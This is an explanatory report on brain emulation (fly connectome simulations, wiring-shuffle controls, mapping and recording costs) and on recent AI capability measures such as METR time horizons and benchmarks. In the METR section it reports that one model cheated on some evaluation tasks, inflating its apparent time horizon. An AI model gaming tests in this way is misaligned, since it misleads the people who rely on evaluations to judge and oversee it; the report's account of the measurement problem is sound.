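MaleCNS became famous within days of its publication in *Cell*. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Oklahoma, connected a simulation of it to the 1993 shooting game Doom. His program converts each frame into signals for 3,335 brightness-sensing and 811 colour-sensing neurons, then translates activity elsewhere in the network into turning, moving and shooting. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in a part of the brain that real flies use for learning.

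This was one of the more serious attempts, because the model could in principle learn by a mechanism like a fly's. But Playground.ru reports that Wormuth had no evidence that the model was learning to survive, and that an earlier version had failed tests of simple conditioning. He told the New York Times that the fly had killed an enemy but probably hadn't learned that it needed to (reprinted in Business Standard as *From dancing to playing poker*, 2026).

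Other developers made simulated flies that play Minecraft, solve a Rubik's Cube and trade bitcoin. Mark Unthank, whose fly can parallel park, said the aim was to find "the dumbest thing we can make it do". In a clip of Super Mario 64 by the developer Jessica Paquette, Mario repeatedly takes off and hits a wall, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Paquette had an OpenAI model write all the code, for fun. Arie Matsliah, a Princeton researcher who worked on FlyWire, told the New York Times that the map had come out just as AI coding tools became able to build such simulations from a few prompts.

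Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, looked for the source code behind these demonstrations. He concluded that most of those he could check do not complete the loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, for example, makes little use of what it sees. Its developer trained it heavily on one song, and it fails on others. Mineault calls the connectome "beside the point" in other projects, where developers trained a flexible program on top of it or retrained the connections themselves.

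If the developer leaves the wiring alone and trains only the output, a simulated fly that plays a game well could owe its skill entirely to the program that reads its neurons. Suppose that program reads the activity of 1,000 neurons and learns which combinations should press which key. It can learn something from any network that responds differently to different pictures, even one wired at random. Engineers sometimes use random networks this way on purpose, a method called reservoir computing.

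### Shuffling the wires

Running the same system with shuffled wiring would test such claims. Each swap takes two connections, from neuron A to B and from C to D, and exchanges their targets so that A connects to D and C to B. After enough swaps, hardly any original connections remain, but every neuron has as many inputs and outputs as before. If the shuffled model plays Doom or walks to its food as well as the original, the fly's particular wiring was not responsible for that performance.

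For a fair comparison, developers should spend as much effort tuning the shuffled versions as the original, and test many of them, because one may fail by bad luck. For a system like Eon's, it would also help to replace the brain model with a few simple rules connecting the sensors to the controllers. If a viewer couldn't tell videos of the two versions apart, the original video would be no evidence that the system needs a brain model. Janelia's virtual fly, described in *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, already walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial network trained on real flies' movements.

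Shiu and colleagues ran a version of this control on their model, which has no body. They randomly shuffled the connection weights, keeping the same set of values. With the real weights, activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every run, but with shuffled weights it did so in only 1 of 100. The test somewhat favored the real wiring, because the team had chosen the global constant to produce this response. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by tuning alone. The result suggests that shuffling the weights would stop Eon's fly from feeding, though its legs would probably still move in a lifelike way. Eon's post does not report such a test.

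Cho and colleagues ran the control on MaleCNS, but to test whether the fly's wiring makes a good artificial neural network for tasks no fly performs. They kept the 25.6 million connections, discarded the synapse counts and signs, and trained a new weight for each connection. One version learned to add numbers up to a total of 100, and another learned to match short English sentences to sequences of signals from a fly's legs.

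| Task | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92.8% | 67.9% | About 0.5% |
| Matching sentences to leg signals | 61.6% | 44.2% | 16.7% |

In a further test of the sentence task, the real wiring beat all 20 shuffled networks, so it has some useful property beyond the number of connections each neuron has. One candidate is the share of connections matched by one in the opposite direction, which is about 30 percent in the real wiring and roughly 0.5 percent after shuffling. To test whether such features explain the advantage, Cho and colleagues suggest using shuffles that preserve them.

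The shuffled networks' scores matter just as much for the fly-brain models that play games. A network with the fly's wiring shuffled can learn to add correctly two times out of three if its weights are trained, so a model's success at a game after training is very weak evidence that the fly's wiring is responsible for it.

Other results are mixed. Cho and colleagues cite a 2026 study of the fly's visual system by Dhiman, in which most of the real wiring's apparent advantage disappeared once the real and shuffled networks started from the same initial weights and the shuffling preserved each neuron's number of connections. They also cite Jin and colleagues, who made the same comparison for a controller that makes a simulated fly walk. Jin's team trained the controller, so even a clear advantage for the real wiring would show only that it helps the controller learn to walk, not that the controller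 walks as a fly does. Popular AI mentions another study that found no consistent advantage from fly wiring in hashing, a way of turning data into short codes.

Part of the disagreement may arise because studies measure different things. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in a fly larva's brain, the size of the overall response depends on the number and strength of connections between neurons, while the exact wiring determines where each input goes. A test that measures only total activity could therefore miss the wiring's effect on where signals go, which a fly depends on to groom when dusty and feed when it tastes sugar.

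MaleCNS allows a stricter test than FlyWire does. Modellers could remove the trained controllers, let the mapped nerve cord drive simulated muscles, and shuffle the wiring of the brain and the cord separately. If the simulated fly still walked with a shuffled brain but fell over with a shuffled cord, they would know that the cord's wiring produced the walking.

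## Fish, mouse and human brains: scanning, recording and simulation, 2005 to 2026

Computers can already run as many simple model neurons as a human brain contains, but nobody has a human or mouse wiring diagram to run on them. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped down to its synapses is a cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the whole, and people have checked less than 2 percent of its neurons. New software and microscopy may cut the price of a whole mouse map from billions of dollars to hundreds of millions. Recording is much further behind than mapping. No known method can record every neuron in a living mammal's brain, so anyone emulating a mouse would have to infer much of what its neurons do from their structure.

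### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

In 2005 IBM and EPFL agreed to simulate part of a brain on Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for his experiments on synapses, led the project, which he called Blue Brain. In a 2009 lecture he promised a simulated human brain within ten years.

Markram's team had no map of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), so they generated one from rules. They filled a volume with copies of real neuron shapes, connected cells whose branches came close together, and deleted connections until synapse density matched measurements. Their main recent model, from 2024, has 4.2 million multicompartment neurons and 14.2 billion synapses in 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its spontaneous activity was comparable to a living animal's, and that it reproduced the results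 of experiments that silenced chosen neurons with light.

The best-known criticism came from the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, in a book extract published in Scientific American as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Seung credited Markram with realistic neurons but thought that the connections were probably wrong and that the project had no clear criterion for success. "Anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim it's like a brain," he wrote. After an IBM rival announced a cat-sized simulation in 2009, Markram had sent reporters a letter calling it a scam. Seung asked how anyone could tell that Blue Brain was different.

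The later comparisons with living animals only partly answer Seung. As with the worm models, a match can come from the wrong settings, and some of the comparisons used data from other areas of cortex than the one modelled. Predicting a result that nobody has yet measured is a better test. The Allen Institute's smaller 2020 model of mouse visual cortex, which had about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, predicted features of the wiring, and independent experiments confirmed some of them. When a later study found that the model's electrical currents didn't match recordings, the modellers adjusted the connection weights and added feedback connections.

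Markram's plan also became the core of the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. The project changed its leadership and turned towards brain atlases and shared computing tools. It ended in September 2023 at a cost of about €607 million, leaving a detailed human brain atlas and a research platform called EBRAINS, but no simulated human brain. The project never had the measurements an emulation needs, so this outcome is weak evidence about whether emulation is possible, though it suggests that money and supercomputers are a poor substitute for those measurements.

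### Networks as large as a human brain

In 2024 Lu and colleagues at Fudan University reported a simulation of 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip also used to train most AI systems. The wiring came from brain scans, including an MRI scan of one of the researchers, according to Schons. The team used the scans to estimate how many neurons each 3-millimetre cube of the brain contains and how strongly the cubes are connected. Each cube holds about 2 million neurons on average, and the scans don't show which neurons connect to which.

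The model had about 560 synapses per neuron, which Schons considers five to ten times too few. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a brain, depending on how often the neurons fired. Lu's team tuned it against scans of brain activity, and across the cortex the simulated signal had a correlation of 0.75 with the real one. The run was a good test of the computing system, but it tested the wiring very weakly, because each point in such a scan averages hundreds of thousands of neurons and a vast number of different networks could produce the same signal.

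Size alone was no longer much of an achievement, since Izhikevich's random network of 2005 already had slightly more neurons than the Fudan model and about 20 times as many synapses. Simulations have since improved mainly in speed, from about 4 million times slower than a brain to about 100 times slower.

Large models can also pass tests that are too easy. In 2021 a Japanese team simulated 68 billion neurons of the human cerebellum, a densely packed region at the back of the brain. During a simulated eye reflex, one type of cell fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range of 20 to 100 measured in various animals. Many incorrect networks would probably have fired within that range too.

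In November 2025, the Allen Institute and a Japanese team ran the most detailed simulation yet of a whole mouse cortex. It had about 9 million multicompartment neurons and 26 billion synapses, and the Fugaku supercomputer took 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. The neurons were far more realistic than Fudan's, and mouse data are much richer than MRI scans. But the modellers had to estimate the wiring from samples and averages, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex at the level of synapses.

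### Why the chips spend their time waiting

Most of these programs update every neuron and synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per simulated second. Each update takes only a few arithmetic operations, but the chip first has to fetch the synapse's values from memory. The outer cortex of a human brain has about 164 trillion synapses. At four bytes each, the traffic for a simulation in real time would be:

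164 × 10¹² synapses × 4 bytes × 10,000 updates per second = 6.6 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second

A current high-end GPU reads about 8 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory. At that rate, even 20,000 of them would run the simulation about 41 times slower than real time, however fast their arithmetic.

A program can avoid most of this traffic by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest, so this cuts the number of updates by a factor of thousands. But the spikes still have to travel between chips, and one neuron's targets may be spread across thousands of chips. Schons says the Fudan model was slow mainly because its GPUs kept waiting for messages from one another.

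Faster chips won't necessarily fix this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak calculating speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by a factor of 1.4. Over twenty years, those rates multiply calculating speed by 59,000, memory speed by 110 and link speed by 29.

### Hardware for one human emulation

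The table compares estimates for running a human brain in real time. Colossus is a computing cluster that the AI company xAI built in 2024 with 100,000 GPUs.

| Estimate | Model neuron | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 4 | Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ as printed, 10¹⁹ corrected | 8,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 5 | Ion channels in each part of the neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
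| Schons | The simplest possible | About 10¹⁹ | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | Five compartments with ion channels | Within reach of Colossus, which peaks at about 10²⁰ | Close to that of Colossus, about 8,000 |

Schons's figure matches the corrected estimate from 2008. He converts it to 20,000 GPUs for a human and 20 for a mouse, and warns that data transfer would still make the human model run slowly. The Fudan run suggests that this warning matters more than the number of GPUs. By simple proportion, running that model in real time with a realistic number of synapses would take 5 to 17 million of the GPUs Lu's team used. Newer GPUs are much better, but probably not several hundred times better at moving data.

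The estimates are also less precise than they look. For a mouse, Schons gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, while the 2025 report he co-wrote gives about 10¹⁴ for similarly simple model neurons. Both recent human estimates leave out neuromodulation and long-term changes in the synapses. Without those synaptic changes, an emulation could not form lasting memories.

AI companies already own clusters large enough to run the simpler models, so hardware is unlikely to be the main obstacle if simple neurons are enough. An emulation with the detail that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed for level 5 would need about 100 machines like Colossus, even if they all ran at peak speed.

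### What has been mapped

| Sample | Neurons | Share of the brain | Neurons proofread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Essentially all | In progress |
| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS, 2025) | About 120,000 | 0.2 percent | About 1,700, or 1.4 percent |
| Human temporal cortex (Shapson-Coe and colleagues, 2024) | About 16,000 | 0.00007 percent | 104, or 0.65 percent |

Several groups have imaged whole zebrafish brains in enough detail to see synapses. The most useful fish for emulation is probably one from a project by Harvard, Janelia and Google. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons for two hours, at about one frame a second, while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other visual stimuli. They then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons put the cost at more than $10 million since 2019 and expected the connectome to be finished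 in 2026.

The recordings are already public as ZAPBench, a test in which a program is given 10 seconds of brain activity and has to predict the next 30. One team trained a deep network on the raw video. With a short stretch of past activity as input, it did better than programs that used each neuron's activity separately, but with a longer stretch it did about the same. Training it on two other fish first didn't help. Such a network is a simulation rather than an emulation, since it includes no wiring. Once the connectome is ready, modellers can check whether adding this fish's wiring improves the predictions. The worm and fly data don't allow this comparison because their maps and recordings come from different animals.

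MICrONS, a consortium funded by an American intelligence research agency, took the same approach with a mouse. It filmed about 75,000 neurons over 14 sessions, then imaged the tissue and used software to detect 523 million synapses. By January 2025, proofreading had confirmed a little over 500,000 connections, about 0.1% of the number of synapses detected.

The human sample came from a patient's epilepsy surgery. It has a volume of about one cubic millimetre but is only 0.17 millimetres thick, so most neurons extend beyond it. That is probably why proofreaders needed only a little over 3.5 hours per neuron, compared with 40 for a difficult mouse neuron. The images fill 1.4 million gigabytes. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. Compression software can shrink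 such images up to 128 times without making neurons harder to trace, which would make storing them expensive rather than impossible.

The next step is to scan about 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 percent of the whole. Two American projects aim to do this, one led by Harvard and the other by the Allen Institute. The Harvard project appears to have lost government support in 2025, but its technical work seems to be continuing.

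### Cheaper ways to trace a neuron

Most of the recent optimism about cost comes from three techniques. PATHFINDER, software that Google Research described in a 2025 preprint, fits most easily into existing projects. It generates many possible ways to join fragments of neurons. A second network, trained on neurons that people had checked, then scores the plausibility of each result's shape over a larger area. For example, a merge error that gives a cell two trunks should get a low score. Google reports that proofreaders working with PATHFINDER covered 84 times as much tissue per hour.

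Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can show finer detail. Technicians soak a slice of brain in chemicals that form a gel, anchor the tissue's molecules to it, and add water, which makes the gel swell evenly in all directions. A light microscope can't separate points closer than about 250 nanometres, but if the tissue has expanded 16 times, that corresponds to about 16 nanometres in the original. In 2025 a method called LICONN used this to trace neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as electron microscopy does. Because light microscopes can detect coloured labels, LICONN also showed details that electron microscopes mostly miss, including which synapses excite or inhibit and where the gap junctions are.

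E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, combines tissue expansion with protein barcodes. Viruses carry genes for 18 proteins into the brain of a living animal, and each neuron makes its own random combination, which serves as its barcode. Researchers later stain for the proteins in several rounds. If two fragments far apart carry the same combination, they probably belong to the same cell, even if the fibre between them is damaged or missing. In a test on mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with a single colour.

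If each protein is either present or absent, 18 proteins give 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, barcodes. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so even if every barcode were equally common, roughly 270 neurons would share each one. Software could usually tell them apart by position and shape. Getting the viruses into the cells is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. The method is also a poor fit for people, because it would require infecting most of a living person's neurons with engineered viruses.

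### From $7 billion to $100 million for a mouse

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate of the cost of a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons, the estimate was $200 million to $300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and another $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough.

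Nearly all of the difference comes from proofreading. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, the speed without PATHFINDER would be 84 times lower, or 800. A mouse brain has a volume of about 5 × 10¹¹ cubic micrometres, so:

5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 800 = 625 million hours

5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 67,200 = 7.4 million hours

Outsourced proofreaders cost about $10 an hour, which makes the totals $6.3 billion and $74 million. The larger total is close to the bottom of Wellcome's range, so the range was reasonable for 2023 methods.

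The $74 million estimate depends on a single preprint, in which PATHFINDER was tested on high-quality images. Images of a whole brain would include damaged and missing sections, which are a main cause of tracing errors, and fibres that run for many millimetres. At 20 nanometres per section, a fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images, any of which could cause a split. If the speed-up across a whole brain were 10 times instead of 84, proofreading would cost $625 million. The 2025 report also gives a more cautious estimate, that better images and software will reduce the cost of proofreading a difficult mouse neuron from about $400 to $80. At $80 for every neuron, proofreading would cost $5.6 billion.

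Even if proofreading cost only $74 million, adding Wellcome's figure for imaging would bring the total to about $275 million to $375 million. Elsewhere in his essay, Schons himself puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which seems easier to defend than $100 million.

Getting the cost down to $100 million requires cheaper imaging, probably by expansion microscopy. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre with a standard microscope. At that speed, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain, and 75 would take about five. That may be affordable, since each microscope costs far less than an advanced electron microscope. But expanding a mouse brain 16 times in every direction would turn it into about two litres of gel. Technicians would have to prepare, label and image the gel in thin slices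 without losing or distorting many of them. LICONN's sample was about 1/500,000 of a mouse brain and E11 Bio's about 1/50,000.

The savings also can't simply be added together, because Google tested PATHFINDER on electron microscope images, while the barcodes work on expanded tissue. A project that uses one approach may gain little from the other.

### The price per neuron

Reconstructing the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. For a mouse, proofreading alone currently costs up to $1,000 per neuron. The table multiplies several per-neuron prices by the number of neurons.

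| Price per neuron | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

With a budget of $1 billion, a mouse map could cost at most about $14 per neuron and a human map at most 1.2 cents. The cost per neuron would therefore have to fall from $1,000 by a factor of about 70 for a mouse map and 86,000 for a human map. PATHFINDER could provide most of the reduction needed for the mouse map if its results hold up.

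The past trend is a poor guide to the human figure. From the worm to recent small animals, the price fell 165-fold in about 40 years, halving roughly every five and a half years. At that pace, an 86,000-fold fall would take about 90 years. But the trend mixes species whose neurons differ enormously in size, and most of the fall came from replacing hand tracing with software, which won't lower the price at a steady rate. Automation could bring the price down much faster, or costs that software doesn't affect, such as cutting and imaging, could limit the fall.

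Imaging is the harder limit for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging one within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Schons multiplies his mouse figure by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for a first human map at current equipment prices. His budget for the first human emulation, including the map, is only tens of billions, so he must expect imaging to become much cheaper too.

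### Why recording lags behind mapping

Once technicians have preserved a dead brain, they can cut it up and have different laboratories image the pieces over ten years, or sooner if they buy more microscopes. Recording, by contrast, has to happen inside a living animal while its brain is whole and working. If modellers want to know how the neurons act together, every neuron has to be recorded at the same time.

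Light is the best way to film many neurons, but brain tissue scatters it. Common laser microscopes reach 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into the cortex, and the best reach about 1.3. This is enough for much of a zebrafish larva but not for a mouse, whose brain is several millimetres deep. Electrodes can go deeper, but each one damages tissue on its way in, so researchers can't put one next to every cell.

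| Animal | Largest recording of single neurons at once | Share of the brain's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | About 80,000, at one frame a second | About 80 percent |
| Mouse | About 1 million, at two frames a second | About 1.4 percent |
| Human | About 100 with one probe, during surgery | About one in 860 million |

Even the zebrafish recordings are too slow to catch individual spikes. A newer method that films voltage directly has followed 25,000 to 33,000 zebrafish neurons at 200 frames a second, but so far in only one fish. Recording a whole mouse brain at that rate would require 14 billion measurements a second, about 7,000 times as many as in the million-neuron recording. Schons estimates that recording capacity has grown about 1,000-fold in 40 years. At that pace, such a mouse recording would not be possible for another 50 years, and light scattering may stop progress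 well before then.

Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to make a complete recording of a human brain at this level. That is a strong claim about future technology, and they mention speculative alternatives, such as tiny implanted sensors that communicate by ultrasound. But nobody has a credible plan for putting billions of sensors into a living brain.

### Inferring function from structure

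The proposed way around this is to learn how structure determines function in animals where researchers can measure both. They would map a worm, fish or fly, label its molecules, and record how its neurons respond when others are stimulated. They would then train a program to predict a neuron's electrical behaviour and the strengths of its synapses from their size, shape and molecules. They would use it to fill in the missing values for a mouse and eventually a human, whose brains they could map but not fully record. In May 2026 the Allen Institute also said a human emulation would need this kind of inference, even with far more computing power.

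The best direct evidence that a synapse's structure reveals its strength comes from a 2021 study. Simone Holler and colleagues recorded the strength of connections between neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to recover memories from a dead brain. But the study covers only one area of cortex, and a synapse's size doesn't show how it will change with experience.

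Some evidence also comes from whole circuits. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of a zebrafish's brainstem that holds its eyes steady. They modelled the circuit with very simple neurons, setting the connection weights from the number of synapses and taking their signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from earlier studies. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. The fly models' success with feeding and motion detection is similar evidence. But all of these circuits do fairly simple, well-understood jobs, and the modellers could use what biologists already knew about them.

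The main evidence against predicting a brain's activity from its wiring alone comes from the worm. In Randi's experiments, the worm's wiring predicted the responses poorly even with the best possible weights, partly because of neuropeptides. Mice also have neuropeptides, made from some 40 to 45 genes, and researchers have sensors for only a handful of them. Labelling receptors in expanded tissue would show where neuropeptides could act, but not when a living brain releases them.

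Seung's extract suggests that larger brains may be easier to model in one respect. The worm's 300 neurons fall into about 100 types, so modellers need a separate description for almost every cell. A human brain has far fewer types than neurons. If cells of the same type behave alike, researchers could measure each type in a few living samples and apply the results to millions of others. They can already take such measurements from human tissue that surgeons remove, which stays alive long enough for electrical recordings. The approach fails if neurons of the same type differ in important ways that a microscope can't detect.

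Schons calls the idea speculative and is surprised that so few people work on it. MICrONS offers a fairly direct test in a mammal, because its wiring and recordings come from the same mouse. Modellers could hide the recordings of some neurons, predict their activity from structure, and compare the predictions with the recordings. But only 1.4 percent of the neurons have been proofread, so a wrong prediction might mean either that structure isn't enough to predict activity or just that the map has errors.

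## General-purpose AI systems, 2020 to 2026

While neuroscientists were proofreading a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, AI researchers went from Go programs to systems that write software, prove theorems and operate computers. Each system is built around a language model. In 2023 the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes. By spring 2026 the task length at which the best model had that success rate had risen to at least 16 hours. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer and slower on work that needs judgement.

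### From predicting text to doing tasks

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. It was trained only to predict text, but it could also translate, summarise and answer questions. If a user typed three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, GPT-3 would usually give the French for it, because that was the most likely continuation of the text.

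A model trained only to predict text is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Engineers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second network to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the model to give such answers more often. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, was the first widely known product of this process.

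The next step uses tasks that a program can mark, such as maths problems with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. In one common version, the model writes several attempts at a problem, each with its working. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The training program makes the words of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. Over many problems, habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a result, become more common. AlphaGo's policy network had learned in the same order, first from human games and then from its own wins and losses.

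OpenAI released o1, its first model of this "reasoning" type, in December 2024. By October 2025 every major general-purpose model had been through such training, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They add that the improvements came largely without bigger training runs and were most striking in fields where answers are easy to verify.

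To make a model act, engineers put it inside another program, called a scaffold or harness. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. To fix a bug, the model might open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again. For programs with windows and buttons, the harness supplies screenshots and converts the model's output into clicks and keystrokes.

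### How to compute a time horizon

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper's main measure is the 50 percent horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts. The human time measures a task's difficulty, and the system usually works several times faster.

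METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight for earlier measurements.)
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
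4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here, p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's first estimate for GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes on the forum LessWrong, was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. For p to be 0.8 at 25 minutes, (25/137)ᵏ must equal 0.25, so k is about 0.81. The rest of the curve follows:

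| Length of task | Chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

An employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 could therefore trust GPT-5 with only very short tasks. The 30-second figure is an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more short tasks. GPT-5 is also more useful than it looks from the curve. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so someone who has learned which tasks it always completes can rely on it for those.

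### From minutes to more than a working day

The table gives METR's estimates. Most are as reported by Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
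| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

GPT-5's figure is higher here than in the worked example because METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the new tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Horizons rose 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, which is a similar pace.

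The last two rows are much less certain than the others. Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR has few tasks that could distinguish a 16-hour system from a 60-hour one, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Despite this uncertainty, by early March 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January she had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

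OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts those runs as failures, 71 if it leaves them out, and more than 270 if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

Doubling a time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI systems as 30-minute tasks. Part of the jump from GPT-4 to o1 was therefore easier than it looks. This objection doesn't apply to the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours, which lies outside that range.

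METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are the best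 evidence so far that skill at checkable tasks carries over only partly to other work.

### Three other measures

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single Capabilities Index, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 125.8, o1 142.3 and GPT-5 150. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Scores rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch dates the change of pace to about April 2024. The points have no natural meaning, so the index shows changes in speed better than it shows how far AI has to go.

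FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors across FrontierMath, and in June 2026 it released a corrected edition that changed 42 percent of all the problems and left 43 in Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on these in September. The model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different editions, and the errors may have lowered the early models' scores by a few points, but they can't explain most of the rise over those 14 months.

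The third test, ARC-AGI-3, doesn't depend on specialist knowledge. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has used two harnesses:

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Not reported |
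| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The standard harness is the same for every developer, and the foundation treats its scores as the comparable ones. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context during a long game. OpenAI cited the 99.9 percent score when it said GPT-6 Astra saturates the test. That is a fair claim about the model and harness together, but the score to compare with March's is 62.7 percent. The gap between the two scores also shows how much an agent's ability can depend on the software around the model.

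### AI research done by AI

If AI systems can speed up AI research, each advance could help produce the next one sooner. The evidence that this has begun comes mainly from the companies that build the systems.

Anthropic says that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day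 of human work. By October, agents were active for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher per calendar day, though running more agents doesn't necessarily produce more discoveries.

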